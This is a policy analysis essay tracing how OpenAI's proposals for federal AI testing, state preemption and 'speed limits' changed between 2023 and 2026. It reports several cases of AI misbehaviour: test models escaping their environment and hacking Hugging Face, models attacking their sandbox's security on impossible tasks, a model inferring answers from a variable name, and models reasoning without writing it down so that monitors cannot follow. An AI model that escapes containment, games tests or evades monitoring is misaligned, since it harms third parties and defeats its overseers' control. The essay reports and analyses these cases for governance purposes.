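| Federal testing | Voluntary | Mandatory before release for the most capable models, once CAISI can do it |
| Other duties | None | Risk evaluations, public reports, audits, incident reports and security for model weights |
| Who decides on a release | The developer | The developer |
| Liability | "Liability protections" for companies that take part | Accountability for severe harms, with no "blanket safe harbors" |
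| State frontier safety laws | Give way for companies that take part | Give way for all developers, with a federal framework in place |

The clearest reversal is in the liability row. Under the 2025 proposal, Larkfield could have earned legal protection just by submitting to a test. The 2026 blueprint rejects "blanket" protection, which leaves room for narrower protection, such as for a company that adopts every safeguard CAISI recommends. OpenAI did not describe how liability would work. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out in its markup of the blueprint that liability is what would give the other duties consequences, yet OpenAI states it only as a principle.

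OpenAI set no penalties either. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says that million-dollar fines, like those in SB 53, are useless against companies this large, and that even billion-dollar fines would probably not be enough on their own. He wants the government to be able to force a company to comply.

### Tests without a veto

The mandatory evaluation is the blueprint's main addition to the state laws. CAISI would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and what risks remain. It would then recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments".

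If CAISI finds that Larkfield's new model can shut down a hospital network, Larkfield may still release the model, but it must publish the findings and explain how it responded. This puts much more pressure on Larkfield than the 2025 proposal, which would have let it keep the result secret. Hospitals could read the report before buying the model, and if one later sued, Larkfield's decision to ignore CAISI's recommendation would be strong evidence of carelessness. But publicity and lawsuits work best against harms that a company can pay for afterward, so they are a poor safeguard against a pathogen that could kill a million people.

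Mowshowitz expects that a sufficiently alarming result would lead the White House and the security agencies to act even if no statute authorized them, and that the major developers would do what officials wanted without being ordered to. If he is right, Larkfield would face pre-release approval anyway, from officials with no published standard to apply and perhaps no procedure for appeal, and a statute could provide both.

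OpenAI also proposed a deadline for each evaluation, which Congress would set. If CAISI missed it because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model "without penalty". Suppose the deadline is 30 days and CAISI can complete one evaluation in that time. If Larkfield and two competitors submit models in the same week, two of the three models can be released before CAISI has finished evaluating them. As the Institute for Security and Technology puts it, the requirement binds "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". A later government could make the requirement nearly meaningless by cutting CAISI's budget, without repealing anything.

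Without a deadline, an understaffed office could block every release by being slow. Congress could deal with that more safely by letting Larkfield sell the model to a few hundred vetted customers until the evaluation ends. This would also suit iterative deployment, which OpenAI invoked twice in describing the evaluation, but the blueprint does not suggest it. OpenAI did want clear thresholds for when an updated model needs a new evaluation, a problem the 2023 essay on superintelligence had left open.

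OpenAI also set no fixed start date. Evaluations would become mandatory "once CAISI has sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity", but OpenAI did not say who would decide when that condition was met. It said CAISI would need permanent legal status, funding, a director who reports to a cabinet-level official, freedom to hire quickly at competitive pay, and access to classified computers.

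Altman made the same case in person that week. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he urged lawmakers to reject any requirement for federal approval before a release. He wanted more money for testing at the Commerce Department and more government scientists who understand cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. The article relies on unnamed people familiar with his message, but the blueprint supports their account. It wrongly presents the visit as an argument for keeping government testing voluntary, because OpenAI had just proposed mandatory testing while objecting to a mandatory license.

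The next day's *OpenAI public policy agenda* (2026) repeated that a federal law should require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models. It also suggested that policymakers begin considering more ambitious ideas, including international governance bodies and "model containment playbooks", which are plans for what to do when a model gets out of its developer's control.

Dean Ball, who had found the 2025 preemption proposal confusing, called the blueprint reasonable. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, he argued that a civilian agency testing mostly in the open is the way to prevent a licensing regime. For him, then, the plan's best feature is that it gives the agency no veto. He worried more about Trump's executive order, because its classified process might become a de facto permit system.

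Anthropic, OpenAI's main American competitor, disagreed and proposed a testing regime modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration eight days after OpenAI's blueprint. Under Anthropic's proposal, the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. In 2023, Altman had recommended to Senator Kennedy that the government have roughly the same power.

The best argument for OpenAI's position is that CAISI's tests may not be good enough to justify a veto. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are no agreed methods for measuring recursive self-improvement, loss of control, or even dangerous cyber and weapons capabilities. An office with unreliable tests would block some harmless models and approve some dangerous ones. But the blueprint rules out a veto altogether, and unreliable tests are only a reason to introduce one later, along with the "new responsibilities"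 that OpenAI expected CAISI to take on in stages.

### Reverse federalism in practice

By June 2026 OpenAI was praising the states as laboratories for frontier safety law, whereas earlier it had praised them only as places to try out AI. The blueprint also added a final step to reverse federalism, in which Congress would adopt the core provisions that the state laws shared and then override those laws.

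The blueprint names three such laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. OpenAI later backed independent audits in a Massachusetts bill. OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* asked states to move toward common approaches if Congress could not act quickly enough. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that Congress should find it easier to establish a single national regime when big states have already adopted similar rules. That is plausible, since Congress can copy provisions that companies already follow.

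But the strategy weakens the case for preemption as it succeeds, because the state laws would differ less. Preemption would still spare companies some duplicate paperwork, but it would benefit them more by preventing any state from later demanding more than the others.

The Institute for Security and Technology raises the more immediate problem of timing. Congress can displace state laws on the day a bill takes effect, while CAISI may need years to develop tests, recruit staff and certify assessors. If preemption comes first, developers could be free of the state rules with no working federal system to replace them. Definitions alone can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later the government still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

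OpenAI replies in the blueprint that it supports preemption only "with this comprehensive federal framework in place". The framework could count as "in place" when the president signs the law or when CAISI completes its first proper evaluation. For Larkfield, these dates might be three years apart.

The gap would probably be narrower than the institute fears. Developers already publish safety frameworks and report incidents under state law, so Congress could copy those duties and have them apply at once. The evaluations, audits and outside assessments would take time. Congress could also keep each state rule in force until its federal counterpart is working. OpenAI has not proposed this, though it would answer most of the objection and add little burden for a company that already complies with the state laws.

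Mowshowitz worries more that, after the handover, the federal government would not enforce the rules, or would enforce them selectively, and that lawmakers would treat the state bills, which he considers weak compromises, as the most they could ask for. He also objects that OpenAI wanted to preempt state laws that address "the same frontier safety risks", a much broader category than laws that impose the same duties. If the federal law required Larkfield to publish its plans for preventing biological attacks, a state might not be able to require a test or safeguard that Congress had overlooked, because the risk would be the same. Mowshowitz would accept a ban on states duplicating the federal rules on audits, safety frameworks and transparency, but he does not want states barred from the whole subject, in case Congress never returns to it.

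OpenAI answered the worry about weak compromises by describing the state laws as the foundation for federal legislation and "not its endpoint", though Congress would still have to write the rest. Mowshowitz called the blueprint highly reasonable and said he would seriously consider a deal along these lines, particularly if the political committees that OpenAI supports adopted the same position. Leading the Future, which Brockman helps fund, was also campaigning for a national framework, but it was campaigning against the legislator who wrote the RAISE Act.

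### Do the rules suit companies that already comply?

Another objection is that OpenAI was asking the government to require what it already did. It had signed the EU's code of practice, it let CAISI and its British counterpart test its models, and it had to comply with SB 53. If Congress made all of this federal law, OpenAI would gain relief from future state laws and have to change little.

This is mostly right about the core of the blueprint, but it overlooks the annual audits and the outside assessments of internal use, which would have been new legal duties for OpenAI. A rule that a company already follows can also be worth having, because it keeps the company from dropping the practice later. When senators asked in 2025 whether OpenAI still maintained its 2023 commitments, Altman would not say directly, and a statute would have made the question unnecessary.

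Binding rules would also apply to competitors that have promised less, which helps the public as well as OpenAI. Without such rules, if Larkfield spends two months testing Heron and a rival spends two days on its own tests, Larkfield loses customers because it was careful.

The blueprint would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognized safety evaluation, which would give companies that want government contracts a strong reason to have their systems tested. But OpenAI did not specify that a system must do well in the evaluation, so a model with alarming results might qualify while a harmless one that had not been evaluated would not. OpenAI already sent its models to CAISI, so it would have little trouble meeting the requirement.

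### The request to strengthen SB 53

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself, although SB 53's disclosure and enforcement provisions did not cover it.

OpenAI's own blueprint had the same gap. It would have required companies to report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models", but these models were still being tested.

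On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents and improve security throughout development. OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Read literally, this definition would exclude a model that broke into a hospital's computers and switched them off without exposing any records.

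The company's September description of the request was better on this point. Lehane wrote that a developer should promptly notify the victim in writing if a model under development or evaluation gets around the victim's security and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. That covers the hospital, but it requires notice only after a break-in has succeeded, whereas the August definition included conduct that "could" lead to one. A good rule would require developers to report near misses to the state and completed break-ins to both the state and the victim.

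Asking for a stricter law right after an embarrassing accident is good public relations, and OpenAI had already strengthened its own monitoring. But the amendment would have legally required OpenAI and its competitors to disclose this kind of incident, which OpenAI could lawfully have kept quiet about.

When events exposed a gap in the rules, OpenAI turned to California, which already had a law it could amend. The blueprint would have preempted that law, and OpenAI would have had to persuade Congress to amend the federal one or find an agency with the power to update the definition.

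### What OpenAI asked of Congress in September

Lehane made the next appeal on September 9, writing that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He asked Congress to act before it adjourned and referred it to the June blueprint for the details, which he summarized as:

- common requirements for testing and independent assessment;
- stronger cybersecurity protections;
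- clear rules for reporting incidents;
- better national preparedness;
- shared measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement.

Some press accounts added to this list. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) included "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among the requests. The only gate in Lehane's post is one that OpenAI had imposed on itself, which required an evaluation of its Astra model's alignment before wider internal use. The blueprint does ask for a federal evaluation before release, but CAISI could not block a release.

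Lehane wanted the rules to apply only to the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems, and he did not want frontier safety policy to become a way of restricting open models. He argued that most open models compete on cost and control and are not at the frontier, but warned in the same post that open models would increasingly approach the current frontier. A capability threshold is consistent with both claims, since an open model would come under the rules when it became dangerous enough. By then, though, CAISI's advice about safeguards may be of little use, because anyone who has downloaded the model's weights can try to remove the safeguards.

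The post did not repeat that CAISI should be unable to block a release, but it relied on a blueprint that rules out such a power. Lehane left some room for compromise by promising to support serious proposals "even when they are not exactly what we would have designed". Five days later, Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI remained the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. If these were the talks in which, according to Stan, negotiators wanted a power to block unsafe models, OpenAI was supporting talks that might produce the veto it had argued against in June.

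Lehane also endorsed four California bills, all of which had passed the legislature and were on their way to Governor Newsom.

| Bill | What it would do | Who carries most of the burden |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Set up a process for designating independent organizations that can assess AI risks | The state and the assessors |
| AB 1405 | Require AI auditors to register, be independent and be open about their work | Auditors |
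| SB 1119 | Require age checks, risk assessments, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots that children use | Chatbot companies |
| AB 1864 | Require companies that make DNA to order, and manufacturers of the equipment, to follow federal screening standards | Gene-synthesis companies |

None of the four bills would let California stop the release of a frontier model, and only SB 1119 looks likely to require much of a company like OpenAI. OpenAI also endorsed the bills after the legislature had finished with them, when endorsing is easier. The endorsements could still matter because Newsom had yet to decide on the bills, and in 2024 OpenAI had opposed a frontier safety bill shortly before he vetoed it. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the four bills, and said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities.

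His comments on SB 813 illustrate reverse federalism. OpenAI would have preferred Congress to set the requirements for independent assessors, so that the rules on qualifications and access to sensitive information were the same nationwide. Because Congress had not done so, OpenAI wanted California to go first.

### From a slowdown to a voluntary accord

Lehane had also written that OpenAI would work with other laboratories on standards "with or without government support". Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in frontier development, and Altman backed the call (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). On September 15, Constantin reported in *Sam Altman* (2026) that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress. Altman said that pacing the technology was different from stopping it.

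OpenAI later said it had also paused training and testing of its most capable models that September, after an AI agent escaped a training environment. OpenAI lost time against competitors, but because the pause was voluntary, it could resume whenever it liked.

On September 21, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* extended the idea internationally, calling for a mechanism to make national and international standards complement each other, with common measurements and ways to report incidents. Curi (2026) reported in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* that the proposal followed talks between the United States and China. OpenAI wanted the United States to lead. OpenAI's post also listed building "an automated AI researcher" among the company's main goals, along with keeping people involved in AI self-improvement. OpenAI was thus asking for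 international standards on a technology it was trying to build, much as it had with superintelligence in 2023.

A week later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a check well before release. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this would be a "safety case", a detailed argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability brings behavior that is hard to predict.

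For Larkfield, a safety case could matter more than the CAISI evaluation. The July incident happened during internal testing, so a government examination just before release would have come too late to prevent it. A safety case written before training continued might have forced someone to ask whether the test environment would hold. The safety case's value would depend on who read it and whether they could stop the training.

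The White House preferred voluntary commitments to legislation. On September 29, President Trump and AI companies signed a set of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, so the accord is not limited to the vastly superhuman systems that OpenAI means by the word.

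Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies, including OpenAI, had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The auditors could therefore start work a month before the companies have settled those standards, which is a small example of the sequencing problem in the June blueprint.

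The accord gives OpenAI one thing it had asked Congress for, outside auditors at competing companies, but without a statute. If Larkfield signed the accord and then dismissed its auditor, the government could criticize the company or perhaps buy less from it, whereas under the blueprint Larkfield would have broken the law. The accord also preempts no state laws, so SB 53 and the others continue to apply.

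OpenAI had already begun a pilot with outside assessors, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16. Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four organizations that study or test AI models, examine OpenAI's alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The pilot includes rules on conflicts of interest and on publishing the results. It may show lawmakers how embedded assessment works in practice, but OpenAI chose the assessors.

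### Speed limits

In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* promised concrete proposals for pacing AI development. The proposals would combine action by AI labs with government measures to change incentives and make monitoring easier.

Lehane gave the idea a catchier name just before the midterm elections, when he told VandeHei and Allen (2026), for *Behind the Curtain*, that people would hear OpenAI "talk more and more about the concept of speed limits". The company planned to propose mandatory safeguards for the most powerful systems and to lobby Congress harder, starting in the session between the election and January 3. VandeHei and Allen expected Democrats to win the House and described the plan as an attempt to align with a less friendly Washington. Some of the proposals were new and others were repackaged, including a campaign to call data centers "AI compute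 campuses".

The fullest version so far is OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman published on November 30. They propose that laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

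The 2026 proposal works more like a series of checkpoints, so "speed limit" is a slightly misleading name for it. Larkfield could train as fast as it liked between two thresholds, but it would have to stop at the second until it could show that its safeguards were adequate. The cap that OpenAI suggested in 2023 would have restricted how much models improved each year. Tying the pace to safety work instead of the calendar is an improvement if the laboratories can agree on what to measure.

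OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a passage of N words, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next at position i, the formula is:

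perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose Heron assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the correct words in a three-word passage. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is 4. On average, Heron's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

The measure's advantages are that it produces a single number, takes little computation, and is not limited to the subjects of a particular exam. OpenAI calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ", though it would use other evaluations as well. But Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that Pachocki admits two serious weaknesses. Scores are hard to compare between laboratories, and they do not reflect what a model gains by reasoning in writing before it answers. Larkfield could teach Heron to work on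 a hacking problem for an hour instead of a minute, which would make Heron much more dangerous without changing its score. OpenAI calculated its published figures on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

The test for passing the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. This is a sensible place to start because a developer that cannot tell what its model is doing cannot rely on most other safeguards. However, Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it.

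According to Faisal, they also do not give the government a role. On November 1 Lehane had promised mandatory safeguards, but four weeks later Altman and Brockman were asking for an agreement among companies. An agreement can come sooner than a law and can apply in countries where Congress has no authority. But every leading developer has to join, including any that expects to gain by staying out, and an agreement raises the same antitrust problem as the 2023 cap. The June blueprint asked for legal certainty so that developers could share threat intelligence, test methods and lessons from incidents, but it did not mention agreeing to hold back a model.

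Amodei published his own plan the same day. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legislation that would let the government block risky training.

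## Whether OpenAI's view of the danger changed

In May 2023 Altman and Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence. In March 2025 Lehane wrote to the White House without mentioning the loss of human control over AI, but by November 2026 Altman and Brockman were proposing limits again. OpenAI may have stopped asking for strict rules and then started again because its leaders became less afraid of AI after 2023 and more afraid in 2026. Its safety documents are a better test of this than its lobbying, because OpenAI uses some of them to decide whether it may release a model.

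### Why the kind of failure matters

Suppose Heron, Larkfield's model, has a 1 in 100 chance of a hidden flaw, and waiting for government approval would cost Larkfield and its customers $50 million. If the flaw makes Heron good at writing scam emails, Larkfield might fix it after $10 million in losses. The expected loss is $100,000, so approval isn't worth the wait, and Larkfield also learns from the misuse. But if the flaw lets one customer do $100 billion of damage before anyone can react, the expected loss is $1 billion. Approval is then worth the wait if the government's test has more than a 1 in 20 chance of catching the flaw.

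More generally, a gate before release is worth having when

p × q × D > C

where p is the chance of a flaw, q is the chance that the test finds it, D is the damage done before anyone can correct it, and C is the cost of waiting, including lessons that the developer learns late. Iterative deployment assumes that D is small for the next model. People who expect a sudden or irreversible failure think D is enormous and want the gate. It's also possible to fear a catastrophe and still oppose the gate, by thinking that the tests are bad and q is close to zero.

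D could be large even if progress is gradual. Models could improve smoothly for years, and the first one able to help design a pathogen could still lead to an epidemic that no later update would reverse.

### The fears of 2023

In February 2023 OpenAI acknowledged that some people in the field considered the risks of AGI fictitious, but wrote that it would "operate as if these risks are existential". In his Senate testimony that May, Altman mostly avoided describing the danger of extinction. Two weeks later, on May 30, he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no mechanism, timetable or policy.

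OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, set out a procedure for acting on the general fear. Staff would rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that risk was high or lower. Staff would repeat the tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled.

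A model reached the critical level for autonomy if it could survive and copy itself in the wild, escape from OpenAI's servers, or do AI research entirely by itself. OpenAI feared that such research could set off an "intelligence explosion", a runaway cycle of self-improvement that people might be unable to anticipate or react to. So the company expected most dangers to grow in measurable steps but allowed for a sudden one at the critical level.

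Governments had very little part in this procedure. OpenAI promised them access for testing and planned independent audits, but its chief executive or a delegate would make the decisions, including whether to release a model, and its board could reverse them. Seven months earlier, Altman had asked for a federal agency that could stop a release.

### Gradual progress and irreversible harm

In March 2025, OpenAI wrote in "How we think about safety and alignment" that it used to view AGI as a "discontinuous moment" when AI would jump from toy problems to changing the world. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is continuous, OpenAI argued, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

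This belief in gradual progress can't explain why OpenAI moved away from licensing, even though it looks like a change of mind and appeared shortly before Lehane's submission. The company had already set out iterative deployment in February 2023, three months before Altman proposed licenses.

Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, would put the belief even earlier. Fortune (2025) reports that he praised most of the March post but accused OpenAI of rewriting the "history of GPT-2 in a concerning way". OpenAI had presented its initial refusal in 2019 to release GPT-2 as a product of the old, discontinuous view. According to The Decoder, Brundage replied that the company had released GPT-2 in stages and that this was already iterative deployment.

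The post is also unclear about how fast a "continuous" change would be. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, called OpenAI's messaging on this confusing in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. OpenAI expected AGI to start transforming the world within a few years, and eventually to make it differ more from today's world than today's world differs from that of the 1500s. Such a change could be continuous and still be much too fast for a legislature to keep up with.

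In March, the month Lehane left misalignment out of his submission, OpenAI still worried about losing control of AI. Its post that month listed misaligned AI as one of three broad kinds of failure, along with human misuse and social disruption, and described outcomes as bad as an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving".

A month later the company revised its framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) closely tracks only dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be "instantaneous or irremediable". A company can't correct such harms by watching its users, and OpenAI conceded in a footnote that new kinds of severe risk may need significant safeguards before any harm has occurred. OpenAI believed both that progress was continuous and that some failures were irreversible. Those beliefs are consistent,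 but together they mean that continuous progress was never a sufficient argument against requiring checks before release.

The revision kept three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High level needs safeguards before release. If it reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. Some definitions became stricter and others looser. In cybersecurity, a Critical model now had to find serious flaws in many well-defended systems, rather than in all software. In self-improvement, the 2023 example was a model that could independently find a way to double computing efficiency. By 2025 a model had to be a superhuman research scientist, or produce a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

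OpenAI stopped tracking, in its framework, two of the dangers that Altman had described to the Senate. It moved self-copying to a list of topics for further research because it considered the threat models too immature to track. It dropped persuasion from the framework, choosing to handle it through usage policies and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) described this as a move from mandatory testing to voluntary consideration. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz doubted this in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, citing the old Critical level, which described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest. It's hard to see why such a model could not do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

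OpenAI also added a clause about competitors. If Larkfield released Heron with High-level hacking skills and few safeguards, OpenAI could weaken its own safeguards in that category. It would first have to confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than Larkfield. This makes some sense because ChatGPT's refusal to help an attacker achieves little if the attacker can use Heron instead. But it means the other companies only have to be more protective than the least careful one.

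A developer that foresees this problem has a good reason to want binding rules for everyone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes AI executives reaching that conclusion in September 2026, as they increasingly saw a race they could not safely slow on their own. OpenAI had foreseen the problem by April 2025, when it wrote a clause about it, but did not propose a mandatory federal framework until June 2026.

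### From "normal technology" to "extreme caution"

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) described two schools of thought. According to one, AI is "normal technology" that society can absorb as it absorbed the printing press, and conventional policy will work. According to the other, superintelligence will develop and spread at a speed humanity has never experienced. OpenAI treated AI at roughly its existing level as normal technology. It wanted minimal new rules for most developers and almost all uses of such systems, and no "50-state patchwork".

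In November 2025, OpenAI doubted that "typical regulation" could do much about superintelligence, which in May 2023 it had treated as the reason for licenses and inspectors. It now suggested working closely with the executive branches of several countries, particularly on bioterrorism and self-improving AI. It was no less worried about the danger, which it called potentially catastrophic, and it thought the whole field might have to consider slowing down as it approached recursive self-improvement.

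Pachocki (2026) was much more worried in his September 6 essay, *An Alien Mind*. Based on internal results, he strongly expected that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He expected the next few years to bring jumps in ability at least as large as those of the previous three. He also feared agents that pursue their own objectives and find ways to bargain with, trick or blackmail people.

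Pachocki's essay undermines iterative deployment in a way the earlier documents do not. Learning from the current model helps only if its good behavior carries over to new situations and to the next model. Pachocki writes that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of when this happens. The company has mainly checked by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. He reports that this method is becoming less reliable because newer models can do more without writing down their reasoning and are better at controlling what they write.

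He concluded that no laboratory could responsibly continue at maximum speed for much longer. He wanted company policies like the Preparedness Framework to become "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. If an agency can stop Larkfield from training Heron's successor until Larkfield meets a standard, Larkfield needs the agency's permission. That is close to the development license that Anderljung and colleagues described in 2023, though he does not use the word "license".

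| Document | Failure feared | How it arrives | Government's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Human extinction | Not specified | Treat the risk as a global priority |
| Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | Misuse; models that escape or improve themselves | In steps, with a possible runaway at the end | Test models; OpenAI decides |
| "How we think about safety and alignment", March 2025 | Misuse, misalignment, social disruption | Continuously | "Common sense rules of the road" and joint testing |
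| Revised framework, April 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, self-improvement | Harm is instant or irreversible | Contribute to risk assessments; OpenAI decides |
| "AI progress and recommendations", November 2025 | Misuse; uncontrolled superintelligence | Gradually, or faster than society can adapt | Few new rules for existing AI; close cooperation on superintelligence |
| Pachocki's essay, September 2026 | Misaligned agents; self-improvement that leaves people behind | Within years, in large jumps | Make safety standards mandatory for continued development |

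OpenAI's view of the danger changed much less than its view of what the government should do about it. OpenAI feared weapons, hacking and self-improving AI throughout, but it proposed a smaller role for the government in 2025 and a larger one again in 2026.

### The case for continuity

OpenAI can argue that it never changed its position. In May 2023 Altman told Senator Hirono that licenses were not meant for the models that existed then, and the essay on superintelligence exempted everything below a "significant capability threshold". In November 2025 the company still wanted light rules for existing AI and something different for superintelligence. On this account, OpenAI asked for few rules in 2025 because its models were still below the threshold, and asked for stricter ones in 2026 as its models approached it.

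This is a good argument within its limits, but it also implies that the call for licenses should return when the models become dangerous enough. OpenAI's own ratings provide a way to check this.

| Rating | What OpenAI asked for next |
|---|---|
| July 2025: ChatGPT agent treated as High in biology, as a precaution | August 2025: California should accept European or federal agreements as compliance with its rules |
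| February 2026: first model treated as High in cybersecurity | June 2026: mandatory federal evaluation, with no power to block a release |
| September 2026: Astra rated Critical in cybersecurity | September 2026: mandatory rules and shared standards for when to slow or stop |

The model from February was GPT-5.3 Codex, which writes software, and GPT-5.4 followed in March, according to AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card*. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) also rates a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. OpenAI's requests became stricter as the cybersecurity ratings rose, which supports the view that it was responding to danger. The first High rating in biology had no such effect. A month later, Lehane asked Newsom for a rule that would have excused OpenAI from most of SB 53.

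OpenAI did not return to licenses even at the Critical level. By its definition, a model at that level could open a new kind of route to severe harm, "with no ready precedent". In 2023 it had justified the exemption from licenses by comparing the risks of existing models to those of other internet technologies. That reasoning can't exempt a Critical model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and built an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. Six days after OpenAI released Astra, Lehane asked Congress for mandatory rules without mentioning licenses.

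OpenAI could still reply that hacking was never the threshold it had in mind, and the other ratings support this a little. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model below High in self-improvement, the category closest to superintelligence, and High but not Critical in biology. In one of the four tests for Critical biology, models predict how well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of various mammals. Astra's best score was 0.45, well below the 0.75 that OpenAI treats as a warning sign. OpenAI admits that such cutoffs are hard to set, and it based this one partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. On this evidence, Astra had not reached Altman's example of a model that helps create novel biological agents.

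OpenAI no longer has a rating for persuasion or self-copying that could show whether a model has crossed the threshold. In June 2023, it told the Commerce Department that developers could need a license for models likely to be more capable than those "previously shown to be safe". Astra was the most capable model OpenAI had broadly released, so it meets that test.

The continuity argument explains why OpenAI wanted few rules for weak models, but not its proposals for strong ones. In 2023 the company proposed licenses and inspections for models above the capability threshold. By 2026 it proposed that CAISI examine those models but have no power to block them.

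### Did experience favor tests without a veto?

A defender of OpenAI can accept all this and still argue that the company simply learned licensing was the wrong tool. The release of Astra gives this argument some support. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It paused the Astra work that did not meet new security requirements, trained the model to refuse more requests for help with cyberattacks, and released it on September 3. When tested with attempts to trick it into giving such help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

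OpenAI also gave the models extremely hard or impossible tasks from a hacking test to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. No regulator had ordered any of this work, and a licensing agency might have needed far longer than four weeks to approve the result.

Tests also go out of date quickly. By the time it released Astra, OpenAI had retired two of its cybersecurity evaluations because models had become too good at them. It was also retiring a biology test in which some early versions of a model had worked out part of the answer from a variable name containing "single_true". If Congress had written the tests of 2023 into a statute, they would be useless by now. This is a reason to let an agency update its tests, as Altman had proposed in 2023, but it has no bearing on whether the agency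 should be able to act on the results.

The experience is also less relevant than it looks. No government has licensed frontier models, so there is no licensing record to compare with OpenAI's. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI attributed the safety of its releases so far, at least for the severe risks it tracked, to the "models' own limitations", so those releases could not show how well a company would handle a Critical model.

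The testing of Astra showed a weakness in tests that cannot delay a release. The UK AI Security Institute had limited time with the model and could not finish testing whether it might evade monitoring during long tasks. The institute found that Astra could solve math problems that take a person about 31 minutes without writing down any reasoning, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor can't read reasoning that the model doesn't write down. OpenAI reported these limitations and still released the model.

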